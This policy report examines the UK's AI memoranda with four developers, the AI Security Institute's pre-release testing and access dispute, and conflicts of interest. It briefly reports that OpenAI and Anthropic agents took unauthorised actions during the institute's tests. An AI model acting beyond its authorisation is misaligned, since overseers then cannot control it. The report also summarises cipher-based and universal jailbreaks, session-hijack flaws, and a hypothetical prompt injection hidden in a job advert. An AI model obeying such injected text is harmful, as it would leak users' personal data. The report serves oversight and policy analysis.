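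Energy costs and regulation, the reasons OpenAI gave for pausing Stargate UK, were both real problems. National Technology News' *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK project over energy costs and regulation* reported that Britain's industrial electricity prices were already the highest in Europe before international tensions pushed energy costs up further. The complaint about regulation mainly concerned copyright. Computer Weekly reported that the government had first planned to exempt AI training from copyright, but musicians and other artists strongly opposed the plan, and in late March 2026 the government adopted a holding position that kept protected works closed to AI developers.

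Several observers thought OpenAI had other reasons for the pause. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of the government's IT, told Computer Weekly that the company was probably reducing its risks before selling shares to the public, and might also be pressing ministers for clearer support. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the complaint about regulation "laughable", since OpenAI would face similar copyright issues elsewhere in Europe. Bloomberg also connected the pause to OpenAI's efforts to limit spending before a stock-market listing.

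Events in Norway give the sceptics some support. A week after the British pause, ITPro's *Has another OpenAI Stargate project hit the rocks?* reported that Microsoft would rent capacity at an Nscale site in Narvik that had been meant for OpenAI. The two cases differ, because OpenAI said it was going ahead in Norway and would get its computing through Microsoft. But in both, OpenAI stepped back from renting directly from Nscale, and British electricity prices can't explain the change in Norway, where electricity is notably cheaper.

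Ministers did not accept OpenAI's explanation. Asked about the effect on the North East, Narayan (2026), in *AI Growth Zones*, replied on 21 April that energy pricing had not changed since the government announced the zone. The Straits Times reported that he also denied that British rules and electricity prices were prohibitive for large data centres. OpenAI knew that British electricity was expensive when it announced the project, which gives his reply some support. But an unchanged price can still be too high, and the reported rise in energy costs is hard to reconcile with his answer unless he meant the pricing arrangements for the zone. The energy minister, Shanks (2026), was more conciliatory in *Electricity*, saying that the government was working to create the right conditions for investment and pointing to the council in which it meets energy and technology companies.

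In a second answer headed *AI Growth Zones*, a week after the first, Narayan (2026) said that investment decisions were a matter for private companies. He had taken the same position in March on a separate plan by Nscale to invest $2.5 billion in British AI infrastructure. When an MP asked what checks DSIT had made before announcing that plan, Narayan (2026), in *Nscale*, replied that it was up to the lead investor to confirm delivery and commercial details. Both answers are correct about who decides, but they are hard to reconcile with the government's press releases, in which ministers presented the same kind of private investment as a result of their own partnerships.

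OpenAI did not treat the pause as a breach of its memorandum. It told ITPro that it was still "delivering on the commitments" to bring frontier AI into public services. The memorandum only commits the company to look for such uses and to explore the growth zones, so OpenAI could fairly claim to have met its terms even if it dropped the data centres altogether.

### Google DeepMind's laboratory and Google's £5 billion

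Google DeepMind's automated laboratory is the most concrete item in its announcement, but the state is neither its customer nor its funder. Kahn (2025), in *Google DeepMind agrees to sweeping partnership with U.K. government*, reported that robots would make and measure hundreds of materials a day, with Gemini serving as the laboratory's "scientific brain". The superconductors it is meant to look for could make medical imaging cheaper. In March 2026 Narayan still expected the laboratory to open that year, but it is unclear whether it did. If it succeeds, it will bring Britain jobs and prestige and give ministers a project to cite.

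The state would be a user under both Gemini offers. The UK government described Gemini for Government as a possible way to automate routine tasks for civil servants. The version of Gemini for England's national curriculum would mainly help teachers with their work. The government said this version would be tested for safe use but did not say who would test it. Both offers were possibilities in December 2025, and neither has a confirmed launch.

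Departments were already using Gemini on a small scale before the memorandum. According to Kahn, the Incubator for AI was testing Extract, which uses Gemini to turn old planning documents into digital data in 40 seconds instead of two hours. A pilot in Northern Ireland had found that Gemini saved teachers an average of 10 hours a week. The 10-hour figure comes from the British government, which was about to announce a partnership with Google, and a pilot average may not hold in ordinary schools. Still, the trials probably shaped the clauses in the memorandum. The government also planned to look at two of Google's security tools, Big Sleep, which searches for unknown flaws in software, and CodeMender, which repairs them.

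Google's £5 billion pledge is far more than these offers would cost to try. It covers AI infrastructure and research in Britain and came about three months before the memorandum, though officials may have been discussing both at once. Google had also agreed that summer to help modernise old government IT. The government listed this agreement and the £5 billion separately, while Kahn's account combines them, so it is unclear whether the pledge includes work for the state.

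Google has since taken on more data-centre capacity in Britain through Nscale. ITPro, citing Bloomberg, wrote in April 2026 that Google would rent London capacity that OpenAI had left open. IBTimes UK described it in October as a separate site in west London. Either way, it was a private arrangement between two companies, and Google DeepMind's memorandum does not mention it.

### Cohere

There is little evidence of what followed Cohere's memorandum. BetaKit reported at the time that the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, had said Cohere was expanding its business in Britain. The evidence so far does not link any departmental pilot, fellowship placement or defence project to the memorandum, though small projects could easily go unannounced, and the MP who asked about deliverables in March 2026 did not ask about Cohere. In his other answer that day, Narayan listed Cohere among the companies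 with memoranda, but his examples of expansion were OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

Cohere's memorandum with Canada, signed at the same time, was more substantial. BetaKit reported that it covered data centres Cohere would build in Canada, and that the Canadian government had already invested C$240 million in the company. BetaKit asked Cohere and the Canadian prime minister's office whether the new memorandum involved money, but neither replied before publication.

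### Would it have happened anyway?

Companies without one of these memoranda received much the same attention from ministers. In the same week as the GOV.UK assistant, DSIT announced that Meta was paying $1 million for AI specialists to work on public services for a year. Meta was not on Narayan's list of memorandum companies two months later. Microsoft, also absent from the list, pledged to invest $30 billion in Britain around the time of President Trump's state visit in September 2025, including use of a large Nscale data centre in Loughton, Essex. According to IBTimes UK, the investment minister, Lord Stockwood, wrote to the local council's chief executive to urge approval, and planning officers cited his letter when they signed off the project. That is stronger help than any of the four memoranda offers. Microsoft reportedly still ended its contract after grid officials warned that the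 site might not get electricity until the 2030s.

A company evidently didn't need a memorandum to get a minister's help, and OpenAI's memorandum did not secure its data centres. The memoranda more likely affect which companies the government works with. In March 2026, an MP asked how concentrating AI partnerships on a few large American companies affects competition. Narayan replied that the government was committed to making its partnerships benefit Britain's own AI industry.

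The GOV.UK assistant is the best example. The government had been testing AI chatbots for its website for a couple of years and would probably have commissioned a similar assistant from some company anyway, but the memorandum gave Anthropic a year of contact with the department that chose the supplier. The known sums are small, or at least unpublished, but the government has a direct interest in Claude being reliable and in the public believing that it is, because ministers have publicly backed a product that will advise people looking for work.

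The state's interest as a customer of OpenAI mostly came before the memorandum, and its interest in the company's London offices would probably exist without it. OpenAI itself did link Stargate UK to the memorandum, but the link is loose. The project was also part of OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme for governments that want their own AI infrastructure, and of a wider package of American investments around the state visit.

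The government still has an interest in the project after the pause, and that interest may now be stronger. OpenAI has built nothing, so it can take its investment elsewhere more easily than a company with a finished data centre could. It has also named regulation as one of its conditions for going ahead, which gives ministers who still want the investment a continuing reason to keep the company content.

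Google has the largest commercial presence in Britain of the four companies, through its £5 billion pledge, its IT agreement and the earlier trials of Gemini. Almost none of this can be traced to the memorandum, though any future sales of Gemini for Government could be. Cohere so far has no sizeable commercial interest in Britain.

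## What did the institute gain, and whose consent does it need?

The institute was testing models from three of the four companies before ministers signed the first memorandum. That access goes back to the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic voluntarily committed before the summit to give the institute their latest models ahead of release, according to *Safety first?*, an analysis by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. Cohere was not among these companies.

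Testing began within months. In February 2024 the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) reported that it had started work on unreleased models. *Third progress report towards ambitions of the AI Safety Institute*, a summary by the trade association techUK, named Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the companies involved. By October the institute had run several pre-release tests and published results for four language models, according to its *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. In the last two months of 2024 the institute and its American counterpart published joint evaluations of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, which they had examined before release.

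So Amodei was accurate when he said in DSIT's February 2025 press release that Anthropic would "continue" to work with the institute. Google DeepMind signed last, after about two years of cooperation that included testing of its frontier models. In a January 2026 question, an MP assumed that the company had let the institute test Gemini 3 before release, but Narayan neither confirmed nor denied this in his reply.

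### What the memoranda added

The best-documented work from the months after the first memoranda concerns safeguards, the filters and refusals meant to stop people from misusing a model. In September 2025 the AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* described voluntary projects with Anthropic and OpenAI. Both companies had shared internal tools and non-public details of their safeguards. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security*, written for a law firm, summarised the companies' own accounts.

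British and American government testers attacked successive versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that screen what users ask and what Claude answers. They found, for example, that they could hide a forbidden request in a cipher, and they discovered "universal jailbreaks", single techniques that defeat the safeguards for many different requests. Anthropic changed the system's design as a result.

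The institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in GPT-5 and in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for users. OpenAI gave the testers access that ordinary customers don't get. It supplied versions of the models that answer requests the public versions would refuse, and it let the testers read the reasoning of the automated monitor that checks for dangerous use.

The memoranda probably did not produce this access. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, within weeks of signing its memorandum, so the testers had probably arranged their work earlier. In its post, the institute credited the companies' openness and its partnership with the American testers, and did not mention the memoranda. Other companies have agreed to similar work without first signing a memorandum. In May 2026 the institute announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards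 and society's resilience. Microsoft had not been on Narayan's list of companies with memoranda two months earlier. The institute announced its research with ElevenLabs in February 2026, four months before Narayan signed that company's memorandum.

The public record shows that the institute's collaboration with Anthropic and OpenAI was already growing before the memoranda and kept growing afterwards. A minister's signature may still have helped in ways that aren't public, for example by making a company's lawyers more willing to approve sharing internal tools.

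The AI Security Institute's clearest new gain came from its agreement with Google DeepMind. On 11 December 2025, the day ministers published the main memorandum, the institute announced a separate research memorandum with the company. The two teams will share data and ideas and publish jointly. One of their initial subjects, chain-of-thought research, extends a collaboration from earlier that year. The other is AI's effect on economic activity, which should help the government understand what is happening to jobs.

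The institute could learn things from the research that it could not learn from outside, because a developer sees far more of its models' reasoning and use than a visiting tester does. But neither research subject involves testing whether a particular model is safe to release. The promise of "priority technical access" is closer to testing, and it appears in the main memorandum, which also covers Gemini for Government.

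There is almost nothing to report about Cohere. The titles and summaries of the institute's posts up to late October 2026 mention Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and ElevenLabs, but not Cohere. This is weak evidence, because the institute doesn't publish all its tests.

### The claim about dozens of fixes

Asked about deliverables in March 2026, Narayan told Parliament that the institute's work helps to find weaknesses in developers' models, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had both "addressed dozens of such issues before releasing their models". He gave no list, dates or breakdown, and it is unclear whether he meant dozens at each company or dozens between them.

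The companies' accounts partly support the claim of dozens of vulnerabilities. According to Whittaker, the institute found more than a dozen in OpenAI's safeguards during the work on GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI responded by changing its products, rule enforcement and filter training. Whittaker's summary of Anthropic's account describes kinds of weakness but gives no count. If one round of work at one company turned up more than a dozen vulnerabilities, a total of dozens across two companies and several later models is believable.

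The words "before releasing" are harder to verify, because an outsider would need to know when the testers reported each weakness, when the company fixed it and when the model came out. The British institute also often works alongside the American one, so it is hard to know how much credit each deserves. The American testers, for instance, found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take remote control of a user's session or impersonate the user. Their demonstration attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

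"Addressed" also does not mean that a safeguard then held. In February 2026, a month before Narayan's answer, the AI Security Institute published an automated technique that still produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The minister's claim is good evidence that the companies act on what the institute tells them, but little evidence of how safe the released models were.

### How a company gives its consent

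In early 2024 the AI Safety Institute said it chose which models to test by estimated risk, based partly on the computing power used to train them and their expected availability. The institute doesn't need anyone's permission to test open-weight models, because their developers publish the files needed to download and run them. In July 2026 it reported on the hacking abilities of two such models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

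Most of the leading American models are closed, meaning they run on computers the developer controls, so the developer decides whether and when to offer an unreleased model for testing. A test that starts a few days before launch leaves little time to fix anything. The developer also decides which version to provide, and can keep changing the model afterwards. In November 2025 the institute reported on a "pre‑release snapshot" of Claude Opus 4.5, meaning the model as it stood at one point before launch.

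Outside evaluators often get limited access to the models they examine, which makes their tests less rigorous. If a tester sees only the public version, a refusal could mean that the model lacks a dangerous skill or that a filter stopped it from answering. That is why the versions without refusals that OpenAI supplied were so useful. The LessWrong post *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* reproduces a passage in which the institute lists what effective testing needs, starting with access.

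The two sides must also agree on confidentiality. A Reuters report carried by ARY News, *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (April 2026), mentions that the institute has agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others to evaluate their models. Public statements show that these arrangements are voluntary and describe the kinds of access the companies gave for the 2025 safeguard work. The statements do not disclose how much notice a company must give, what the institute may keep, or whether a company can object to publication.

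The institute then runs its tests, keeping the details of its methods confidential so that developers can't prepare a model to do well on them. It reports weaknesses to the company and informs the government, and the company decides what to fix. In November 2024 the AI Security Institute explained that it could not publish all its results because they often contain sensitive material. Working instructions for bypassing a safeguard are clearly sensitive, but a company might also call a finding sensitive because it is embarrassing, and outsiders can't tell which is the case.

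Ministers won't confirm which models the institute has. When asked in January 2026 whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given it their newest models before release, Narayan replied that the government gives no "running commentary", for commercial and security reasons. In March, Narayan (2026) used the same words when an MP asked what the department knew about the institute's assessment of Grok, xAI's model. The secrecy protects companies' release plans, but it also means Parliament gets the same answer whether a company has cooperated or refused.

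Parliament has had trouble reaching the institute too. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* on 7 September 2026, Byrne (2026) complained to the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, that MPs had asked in July to meet the institute and had heard nothing definite until that week. The institute then proposed a date during a recess, when the members would be unavailable.

### The access dispute of 2026

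In spring 2026 the voluntary system seemed to be working well. Anthropic let the institute test Claude Mythos, a model with unusually strong hacking skills. In June a minister told the House of Lords that the institute was one of only a few organisations to have both Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model, before release.

That same month the American government temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which cut off users abroad. According to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language retelling of a Financial Times report, American officials acted after discovering a jailbreak. Washington lifted the controls on Fable 5 in July. By August, according to the same article, the Cabinet Office had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks to Britain of losing access to the newest technology.

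Anthropic released its next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, only to approved partners. About a week later the Financial Times reported that the institute had not received it, although comparable American organisations had. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, the newspaper said this was the first time a major model had been withheld from the institute before launch. Ministers don't say what the institute tests, so that claim depends on the newspaper's sources.

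The Cabinet Office did not deny the report. In ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, a spokesperson said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's most powerful model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release the previous week. When Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the Commons, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, agreed that AI posed risks to national security. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* does not quote him on access to the model.

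De Zoete gave the fullest official explanation in a letter to a parliamentary committee that month. The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us* quotes the institute as saying in the letter that Anthropic had made clear "that no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". The letter also mentioned the institute's "long-standing arrangements" to test models from the major developers. De Zoete added, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*, that the institute's trusted relationships let it test models representing "industry-wide capability jumps". That wording would allow a company to release some models without the institute testing them.

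The letter describes a general limit on foreign access rather than a refusal aimed at the institute. Consistent with that, the European Union's cybersecurity agency did not have Mythos 5.1 either, and began testing the older Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. The letter does not explain why Anthropic set the limit, and the company declined to comment. According to Minval Politika's retelling, some British officials suspected that Washington had asked for it, though nobody had confirmed this.

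On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from the institute until the American government had tested them. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters report, says Politico relied on two anonymous sources, a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official. The request reportedly came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which handles cybersecurity policy in the White House. The official said the government wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. Asked why, the official said it was "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

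Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected the request to Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which the companies had launched two days earlier. A British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg, whose article Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The evidence that Washington made a request is therefore fairly solid. It is less certain whether the companies complied, since OpenAI declined to comment and Anthropic did not immediately answer.

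Mint wrote that Anthropic "appears to have followed the request so far", citing Mythos 5.1. That may be right, but Anthropic withheld the model more than three weeks before the report, and no one has publicly shown that the request covered it. The official's remark about a policy for every new model suggests that it did. But the institute tested GPT-6 Astra before release, which seems to conflict with such a policy. The simplest explanation is that American testers had finished with Astra first and the policy imposed a delay rather than a ban, but this is a guess.

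Even a delay would stop the institute from helping to fix a model before its public release if the American review lasted until launch. It could still buy access afterwards, like any customer, but without the special versions and internal tools that made its earlier work so productive.

### What the British government recovered

The timing was bad for Burnham, who was at the United Nations in New York that week, proposing that the institute take a leading role in AI regulation and safety. Talks followed with the American government and the companies. Narayan (2026) gave the government's account on 12 October in a speech at Imperial College London, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*. In the passage The Tribune quotes, he said ministers had been working for weeks "to retain access" to the most powerful models before release. Some of those discussions had taken place at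 the United Nations, and others at a meeting of AI developers that the King hosted in Scotland. Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, "including Gemini 4 Argon".

Narayan's example, Gemini 4 Argon, is a Google model, and the reported White House request went to OpenAI and Anthropic. The example therefore shows that one American company was cooperating, but not that the other two had resumed giving the institute their newest models. Narayan may have had agreements with them that he could not announce. Infosecurity Magazine went well beyond what he said when it reported that testing had "resumed" after the Trump administration had blocked access for every testing body outside the United States. The institute had tested Astra only weeks before, and the September reports described a request rather than a block.

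Of the three companies, only Google had promised priority access in writing, but the evidence doesn't show that this promise made the difference. No report says that Washington asked Google to withhold Argon. Google DeepMind belongs to an American company, so the American government could presumably make the same request of it.

Anthropic was the first company to sign, had worked with the institute for more than two years, and in March was building an assistant for the government's main website. Even so, it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the institute without breaching the memorandum. According to the institute, the two sides were still talking every day.

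The reported obstacle was the US government, and none of the reports attributes the missing models to a dispute over a contract, a price or an investment. OpenAI let the institute test Astra even after the institute disclosed in August that OpenAI and Anthropic agents had taken unauthorised actions during its tests. That counts against the more natural suspicion, that companies withheld models in retaliation for bad results. A company may have commercial reasons to grant a request from Washington, especially when refusing could bring back export controls, but that is different from a dispute with its British customer.

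Observers disagreed about whether the problem would last. In TNW's account, Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation, called the Mythos decision "just the start". He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset, and that a British strategy relying on the institute beyond the next two years was "unserious". The opposing view was that withholding one model might be an isolated decision. TNW sensibly suggested watching whether Anthropic's next frontier model reached the institute before release. The reported request two weeks later supported McBride's view, but Narayan's October speech suggests that Britain could still negotiate.

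For the most advanced American models, then, the institute seems to need the developer's consent and at least Washington's tolerance. The memoranda address only the developer's consent. In November 2026 a House of Commons committee listed the lack of a legal power to access models among ten weaknesses in British safeguards, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. At the end of that month, in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, Burnham was still asking companies to be transparent and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation. A British law could require companies to do what he asked, but it could not lift an American export restriction.

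## Does one agreement covering both roles create a conflict of interest?

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, responded to the AI Security Institute's change of name by calling for independent evaluation "insulated from industry partnerships". She also warned against superficial checks that clear AI systems before they are ready. She was writing about AI in defence and did not mention the memoranda, but her principle would rule them out. Taken literally, it would also rule out most of the AI Security Institute's work on unreleased models, because developers supply the models and the internal tools.

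As long as testing is voluntary, the government needs some partnership with AI companies to carry it out. Buying a company's products and seeking its investment are separate from testing, and could influence an assessment in several ways.

### How commercial ties could bend an assessment

Officials worried about upsetting AI companies well before ministers signed any memorandum. According to TIME's *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025), the government asked in 2023 for the weights of the leading models, which are the numbers that make up a trained model and a developer's most valuable property. The companies refused. Officials dropped the request when they realised that they could run the tests they wanted through a chat interface, and they decided that keeping the companies friendly mattered far more than pressing them. Some researchers feared that a company watching the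 tests could adjust its model to pass, so the companies agreed, as a compromise, not to log them. Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, told TIME that the institute wants to stay on good terms with the companies and has little choice under a voluntary system.

That fear came from the lack of a legal power to demand models, and no sale was involved. A commercial deal makes it worse only if the company would end both relationships at once, or if officials believe it would. No clause in the memoranda links the two. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes a system that depends on the companies' goodwill, but the interruption it discusses followed a White House request and ended after 17 days. Still, even without a written threat, officials can see that the executives who grant access also decide where to build offices and data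 centres.

A department also wants its own projects to succeed. In the press release on its Google DeepMind partnership, DSIT announced that a technology pact with the United States had helped secure over £24.25 billion of private investment in November 2025 alone. It gave this as £516,000 a minute, although the correct figure is about £561,000. The institute can't give ministers comparable news to announce, and its best work might be a report that a product they have just praised will help a hacker.

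Pressure on the institute to soften such a report could come without a direct order, through the next budget, the choice of which model to test first, or a manager's sense of which news is welcome. This argument is the author's own, and it holds only if someone who cares about the investment has some say over the testing. That was the case in 2025, because the same Secretary of State was responsible for both, and it would have been the case without any memorandum. In January 2025, a month before the first signing, TIME made the broader point that the government had reason not to antagonise people who could expand or withdraw a local industry.

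The government risks embarrassment mainly once a product is in use. The UK government says the OpenAI-powered tool that sorts consultation responses did in minutes a job that takes officials weeks. If testers found that one cleverly worded response could make the model misfile the others, ministers would have to explain the flaw and defend any decisions they had based on the sorting. They would probably prefer to fix it quietly, though they would also know that getting caught hiding it would be worse than admitting it. Embarrassment therefore seems more likely to affect when and how fully the government discloses a flaw than whether testers look for one. The memorandum again adds little to the risk, since officials were using OpenAI's models before Kyle and Altman signed it.

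The companies can use the partnership to sell their products. Before the pilot of the GOV.UK assistant had begun, Anthropic's regional head, Pip White, said in the company's announcement that the partnership "demonstrates how frontier AI can be deployed safely for the public benefit". The announcement also mentioned Anthropic's work with the institute and then its education projects with the governments of Iceland and Rwanda. An official in another country could easily conclude that British testers had approved the product.

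The institute can identify dangers but can't certify that a model is safe, because, as Irving told TIME, the science of testing is not strong enough to rule out all risks. The endorsement probably misleads outsiders about the assessment more than it changes the assessment itself. It does make a harsh finding more damaging, both for the company and for the ministers who endorsed the company. But it also gives the institute some protection, because a company that advertises its work with the institute would look bad if it stopped cooperating.

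A conflict of interest can also develop more slowly, as the government comes to depend on one supplier. Kirkwood (2025), in *UK Deepens Dependence on US Tech with New OpenAI Partnership*, argued that such deals lock a few large companies into critical public infrastructure and may put them beyond the reach of regulators. Engadget's *OpenAI is getting closer with the UK government* suggested that regulators who depend on a company's tools may favour that company in policy decisions. The institute isn't a regulator, but the same reasoning applies, because a department that can't run a service without a particular model won't welcome evidence that it should switch the model off.

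The government can start to depend on a company before buying anything from it. Kirkwood cites a government source who told the Guardian that a deal with Google Cloud had not gone out to public tender "as no money was changing hands". Free training and engineering help can leave officials familiar with one company's products by the time a competition opens. The memoranda plausibly matter most at this stage, because they encourage such early contact.

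Having several suppliers helps. Engadget pointed out that the OpenAI memorandum left the government free to take an offer from Anthropic, and Bathgate reported that civil servants would have tools from the three most prominent developers. But the choice is less useful once programmers have built a service around one model, and it offers little protection against American export restrictions like those that cut off Anthropic's users abroad in June 2026.

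Kirkwood also worried that the government would depend on OpenAI for its understanding of risk. Under the memorandum, the two may work together to "deepen knowledge across government" about what models can do and the dangers they pose. She expected this to keep attention on "bogus debates about existential risk" and away from climate damage and unfair automated decisions. A company that briefs officials can steer them towards some subjects. But the institute runs its own tests, many of them on cyber attacks and weapons, which makes it one of the government's better defences against relying on a company's account.

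### The case for keeping the roles together

The institute does not issue licences, so a company has much less to gain by influencing it than by influencing a regulator that can keep its product off the market. The institute can only send the company a list of faults and perhaps publish a critical report. The company may even want the list. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team (the staff who attack models to find weaknesses), told the New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us". Kyle had stressed in Munich that testing was not a barrier to the market, although he was reassuring companies rather than responding to a charge of conflict of interest.

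This is a good but incomplete reply to the suspicion that companies are buying approval. Ministers and customers can act on a finding even when the institute can't. The institute also often doesn't publish its results, so its silence about a model could mean that it found nothing or that it found something serious. The reply may also become outdated. In August 2026 Narayan told Reuters that the government would consider making companies test models before deployment if necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. Such a law could reduce the fear of losing access, but a company would gain more from a lenient test if its product's release depended on the result.

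Another defence is that customers want safe products. Kyle came close to making this argument in Munich when he said that "security and innovation go hand in hand". This report extends it to the government as a buyer. If a public service fails, the government faces angry users and wasted money, so it has good reason to learn about faults early. Unlike most customers, it employs expert testers who can find them.

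A department has a strong interest in private warnings about faults before it launches a service. After the launch, it may still want to know about a fault but not want anyone else to know. Its idea of safety is also narrower than the institute's. An assistant for jobseekers has to give accurate advice and protect personal data, and it can do both well even if the underlying model would help someone make a biological weapon, so a department could want a safe service and still have little interest in the institute's most important finding.

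Purchases could also give the state some leverage, though this is again the author's own argument. The institute can't compel a company to hand over a model, but a department can refuse to buy one that the institute hasn't tested. The department could also ask for several weeks' notice before a release, a version without the usual refusals, and a right to publish. In 2023 British negotiators were asking companies for their most valuable property and seem to have had little to offer in return. If officials kept testing and buying completely separate, they couldn't use contracts to get better access.

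So far this leverage is mostly theoretical. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 even after DSIT had selected the company for the GOV.UK assistant. The government's leverage is also greatest before it chooses a supplier. Once a service is running, the company knows that replacing its model would be slow and expensive.

The last defence, also the author's own, is that one published document is more open than several private ones. Anyone who reads the OpenAI memorandum can see that the same department is discussing data centres, public services and security research with the same company. With separate papers, fewer people would notice the overlap, and the paper about testing might never be published, just as the detailed terms of the institute's access have not been. Critics of bundling should take this seriously, because they have relied on the published texts themselves. But the argument supports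 publishing rather than bundling, since ministers could sign two documents, publish both on the same day and mention each in the other.

### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how a commercial deal could make publication either harder or easier.

Suppose publishing a finding has a benefit of 3, continued access to the company's models is worth 20, and there is a 10% risk that the company will respond to publication by ending access. The expected loss is 10% of 20, or 2. That is less than the benefit, so an official who weighs the two should publish.

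If the official would also lose a commercial project worth 20 along with the access, the official has 40 at stake. The risk is still 10%, but the expected loss is now 4, so the official withholds the same finding.

Finally, suppose the company values the government's business enough to hesitate before retaliating, so the risk falls to 5%. The expected loss is again 2 (5% of 40), so the official publishes.

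| Situation | Value at stake | Risk of losing it | Expected loss | Benefit of publishing | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access only | 20 | 10% | 2 | 3 | Publish |
| Access and a commercial project | 40 | 10% | 4 | 3 | Withhold |
| Access, project and customer leverage | 40 | 5% | 2 | 3 | Publish |

With 40 at stake, the official should publish whenever the risk is below 7.5%. Leverage therefore has to cut the original 10% risk by more than a quarter to offset the added project. A cut to 8% would not be enough, since the expected loss would be 3.2, still above the break-even of 3. Bundling can make the official more or less likely to publish, depending on how much the company wants the government's business, which is hard to judge from outside.

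The result also depends on who decides what to publish. Someone who cares only about testing would count only the 20 for access. If leverage cut the risk to 5%, that person's expected loss would be 1, and publishing would be easier than before the deal. In theory, the best arrangement would let the state bargain as a customer while someone with no stake in the project decided what to publish.

Losing access also differs in kind from losing the commercial project. Access lets the institute find the next flaw, so protecting it is part of the duty to assess models, even if an official is sometimes too cautious about it. The commercial project doesn't help the institute assess models. If the project's value changes the decision, an outside interest has influenced the assessment, which is a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense.

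Real officials can also delay a report, remove details or choose milder words instead of publishing in full or staying silent. If a vaguer report had a benefit of 2 and only a 1% risk of retaliation, it would be a better choice than full publication even with no commercial project involved. Commercial pressure is therefore more likely to lead to softer wording or a later date than to complete silence.

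### A flaw in a live service

In a hypothetical case, a government website has an assistant that runs on a company's model and remembers what people tell it about their health, debts and job searches. The institute then discovers that an attacker can make the assistant reveal a user's details by hiding an instruction in a job advert.

The institute would tell the company first, as it does with other weaknesses. The department that runs the service needs the warning just as urgently, because it can switch the assistant off the same day, while the company may need weeks to repair the model. Yet none of the four memoranda requires anyone to tell the department. If an attacker had already taken personal data, the organisation responsible for the service would normally have to report the breach to the Information Commissioner's Office under data protection law. The people whose details are at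 risk would also want to know, as would banks and foreign governments that use the same model.

Publishing a working attack before the company has fixed the flaw would be reckless, so some delay is reasonable. The harder decision is what to publish after the fix. The institute would presumably write the report, but it is part of the Cabinet Office, and ministers can get involved in what it publishes. In November 2026, according to 10 Downing Street, the prime minister asked the institute to publish a letter in which it had briefed him on the growing risks of AI. This shows that the institute doesn't always make these decisions by itself, but not that the prime minister could have stopped a report he disliked.

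In 2025 DSIT would have suffered the damage. The department ran digital government, included the testers and had signed the memorandum. The same Secretary of State would have received the testers' finding, answered for the failed service and met the company to discuss its investments.

The answer changed in July 2026, when the Government Digital Service moved to an enlarged Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*. The institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which also became responsible for getting the public sector to use AI. If the Government Digital Service ran the faulty assistant, the testers would now be reporting on another department's project. But a well-publicised failure would also hurt their own department by making it harder to promote AI in the civil service.

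Outsiders may be unable to tell whether the institute delayed a report on a security flaw to protect users or to protect ministers. They could compare the case with a similar flaw in a product that the government doesn't use. If the institute published that report a week after the fix, but waited a year after the fix when the government used the product, the government would need to explain the difference.

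The commercial relationship would also help in this case because the government can stop using a dangerous product, even though the institute can't take it off the market. People who used the faulty government assistant might therefore be protected sooner than customers of a bank whose chatbot had the same flaw.

### One document, one department, one government

There is a potential conflict of interest, because the state's commercial interests could improperly influence its assessments. The memoranda account for only a small part of this conflict, which arises mostly because one department, and the government as a whole, combines both roles.

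Splitting the agreement into two documents would be easy but would change little. When the AI Security Institute signed its own research memorandum with Google DeepMind, the same minister was still responsible for both documents. A split would remove the single signature and make it a little harder for a company to present testing and sales as one relationship.

A single agreement might also change the negotiations. The government's investment unit worked on at least two of the memoranda, and officials who negotiate everything together can accept a vague promise on security in return for a more favourable one on investment. This is the author's inference, and the published texts do not show whether officials made such a trade. With separate agreements, the institute's staff could at least negotiate their own terms.

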